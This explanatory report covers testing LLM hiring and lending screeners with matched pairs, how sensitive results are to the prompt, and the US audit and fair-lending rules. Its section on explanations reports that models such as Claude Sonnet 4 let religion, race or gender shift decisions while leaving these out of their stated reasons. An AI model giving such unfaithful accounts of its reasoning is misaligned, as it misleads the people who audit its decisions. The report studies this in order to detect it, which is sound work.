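Step 4 needs a separate test, because the gap checks don't measure validity. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, developed one that doesn't depend on human ratings. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they had LLMs write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They paired it with stronger versions, made by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions, made by removing one to three required ones. In a third type of pair, the two résumés had the same qualifications but different wording and different signals of race and gender.

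Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose. A good screener would pick the stronger candidate in unequal pairs and decline in equal ones.

When two candidates differed in only one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which LLM had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so 83% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini only 50% to 59%. When the candidates differed in three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 picked the stronger one at least 98% of the time. An employer checking a new prompt should include pairs with a single difference, because a model may still choose correctly on easier pairs even if the prompt has made it less accurate.

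For most models, the errors were refusals to choose, but Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. When two candidates were equally qualified and their group was signaled explicitly, such as by an award from a professional association for that group, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time and the other groups 24% of the time on average.

Castleman and colleagues also repeated the test with two rewordings of the prompt, one by an LLM and one by a person. The table shows results for software engineering jobs with the original prompt, the LLM rewording and the human rewording, in that order. The last row is calculated from the published figures for all nine models.

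| Model | Picked the stronger candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96%, 87%, 69% | 37%, 33%, 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90%, 88%, 80% | 90%, 70%, 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97%, 97%, 95% | 95%, 72%, 85% |
| GPT-5 | 94%, 94%, 94% | 98%, 88%, 94% |
| Average of nine models | 87%, 86%, 81% | 76%, 69%, 80% |

With the human rewording, Gemma did much better on equal pairs, but mostly because it had become more reluctant to choose anyone. It also declined to choose in 31% of unequal pairs, up from 4%. With the LLM rewording, Claude Sonnet 4 remained 97% accurate on unequal pairs but picked a winner in 28% of equal pairs, up from 5%. An evaluator could have accepted either prompt after testing it on only one kind of pair.

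The researchers conclude that their findings hold across prompts. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, but an employer uses one model, and some models' results changed a great deal with the prompt.

These accuracy figures are probably optimistic. When the researchers built the test from real résumés posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. In real hiring, one candidate also rarely has all of another's qualifications and more.

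Picking the stronger candidate doesn't guarantee consistent decisions either. In Chen and Xiao's test of résumé style, Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs. Yet 30% of its comparisons between candidates came out differently when the researchers changed the style of the résumés but not the facts.

### Why the model's reasons can't replace a matched test

Reading a model's explanations can miss bias that matched pairs would reveal, though it is easier than running thousands of pairs. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the explanations for hiring decisions that changed with the applicant's name. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models leave out of their explanations. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hiring, loan and university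 admission decisions.

For each task, an LLM read 30 applications and proposed details that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style. The researchers then tested each detail on up to 2,500 applications, using two versions of each that differed only in that detail. They counted it as a hidden influence if it met two conditions:

- Among the pairs where the decision changed, significantly more changed in one direction than in the other, after a correction for the number of details tested.
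- The model cited the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other.

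In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-associated names, and their explanations did not cite gender or race. Most of these effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, so only a few in every hundred ordinary decisions would depend on the name, and the explanations would not show which ones.

When a model mentions a detail, that doesn't prove the detail influenced its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background but dismissed it as irrelevant. Of 30 hidden influences in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok. A reviewer who counted mentions of race could therefore reject the less biased model.

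The study has limits. The software that rewrote the applications sometimes changed more than the intended detail, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed details for this reason. The 95% interval includes zero for about a third of the reported effects, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result. The hiring test covered only one software engineering job. A hidden influence isn't always unfair, since an employer may have good reason to value something like fluent English.

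Explanations are still worth checking for other problems, such as the unequal reasons for denial that Agarwal and colleagues found in mortgage decisions.

### What to record and when to test again

The employer should save the complete text the model receives, including the system instruction and the job advertisement, with the parts in their original order. It should also record the exact model version, the temperature, any reasoning setting, and the software that redacts applications or reads the model's answers.

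Even the markers that separate instructions from answers can affect how often a model scores the stronger candidate higher. When Chen and Xiao switched Llama 3.1 8B from plain text to the chat format it had learned in training, the share of pairs in which it did so rose from 62% to 78%. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the share rose from 32%, worse than guessing, to 55%. An employer who recorded only the prompt's wording, and not the chat format, could not reproduce either result.

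After a change, the employer can reuse the second set of applications if nobody has used it to choose or adjust the prompt. The employer should also repeat the test regularly, even when nothing seems to have changed, because a gap can grow under the same prompt, as Bowen and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo.

### What American rules require

Neither New York City's hiring law nor the federal lending rule calls for a new audit when only the prompt changes.

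*The Rules of the City of New York* prohibits an employer from using an automated hiring tool more than a year after its last bias audit. The audit rule has no separate requirement for a changed prompt or model. An employer could audit a tool in January, add an anti-bias instruction in February and rely on the January audit for the rest of the year. This assumes that the new prompt doesn't make it a different tool, and the audit rule doesn't specify whether it would.

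The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an audit must normally use records of the tool's past decisions, which may come from several employers. If those employers use different prompts, the combined result may not match the result for any single employer. The published summary must include the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection rates and impact ratios, but it need not include the prompt or the model version. An auditor may use test data when there are too few records, and DCWP sets no requirements for such data, so it could include matched pairs. The law requires no particular action if an audit finds a disparity, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

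Estimates from records of past decisions can be too imprecise to detect small gaps. In the example audit in the city's rules, the tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, an impact ratio of 0.85. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.60 to 1.21. Gaebler and colleagues' estimates from real applicants were also too imprecise to detect small gaps.

Enforcement has been weak but may become stricter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

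In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a neutral lending policy could be illegal because it harmed one group more than another. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover such cases. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the change took effect on July 21, 2026, and intentional discrimination, including through proxies, remains illegal.

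Matched tests therefore remain relevant to lenders. If a model charges more when only the applicant's race changes, it is treating otherwise identical applications differently, not applying a neutral policy with unequal effects. Whether a court would call that intentional is a separate question. The new rule also bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes, so an instruction to favour a disadvantaged group would be harder to justify.

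Lenders still have to consider unequal effects when making home loans. LexBlog's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still applies and that state laws are unchanged.
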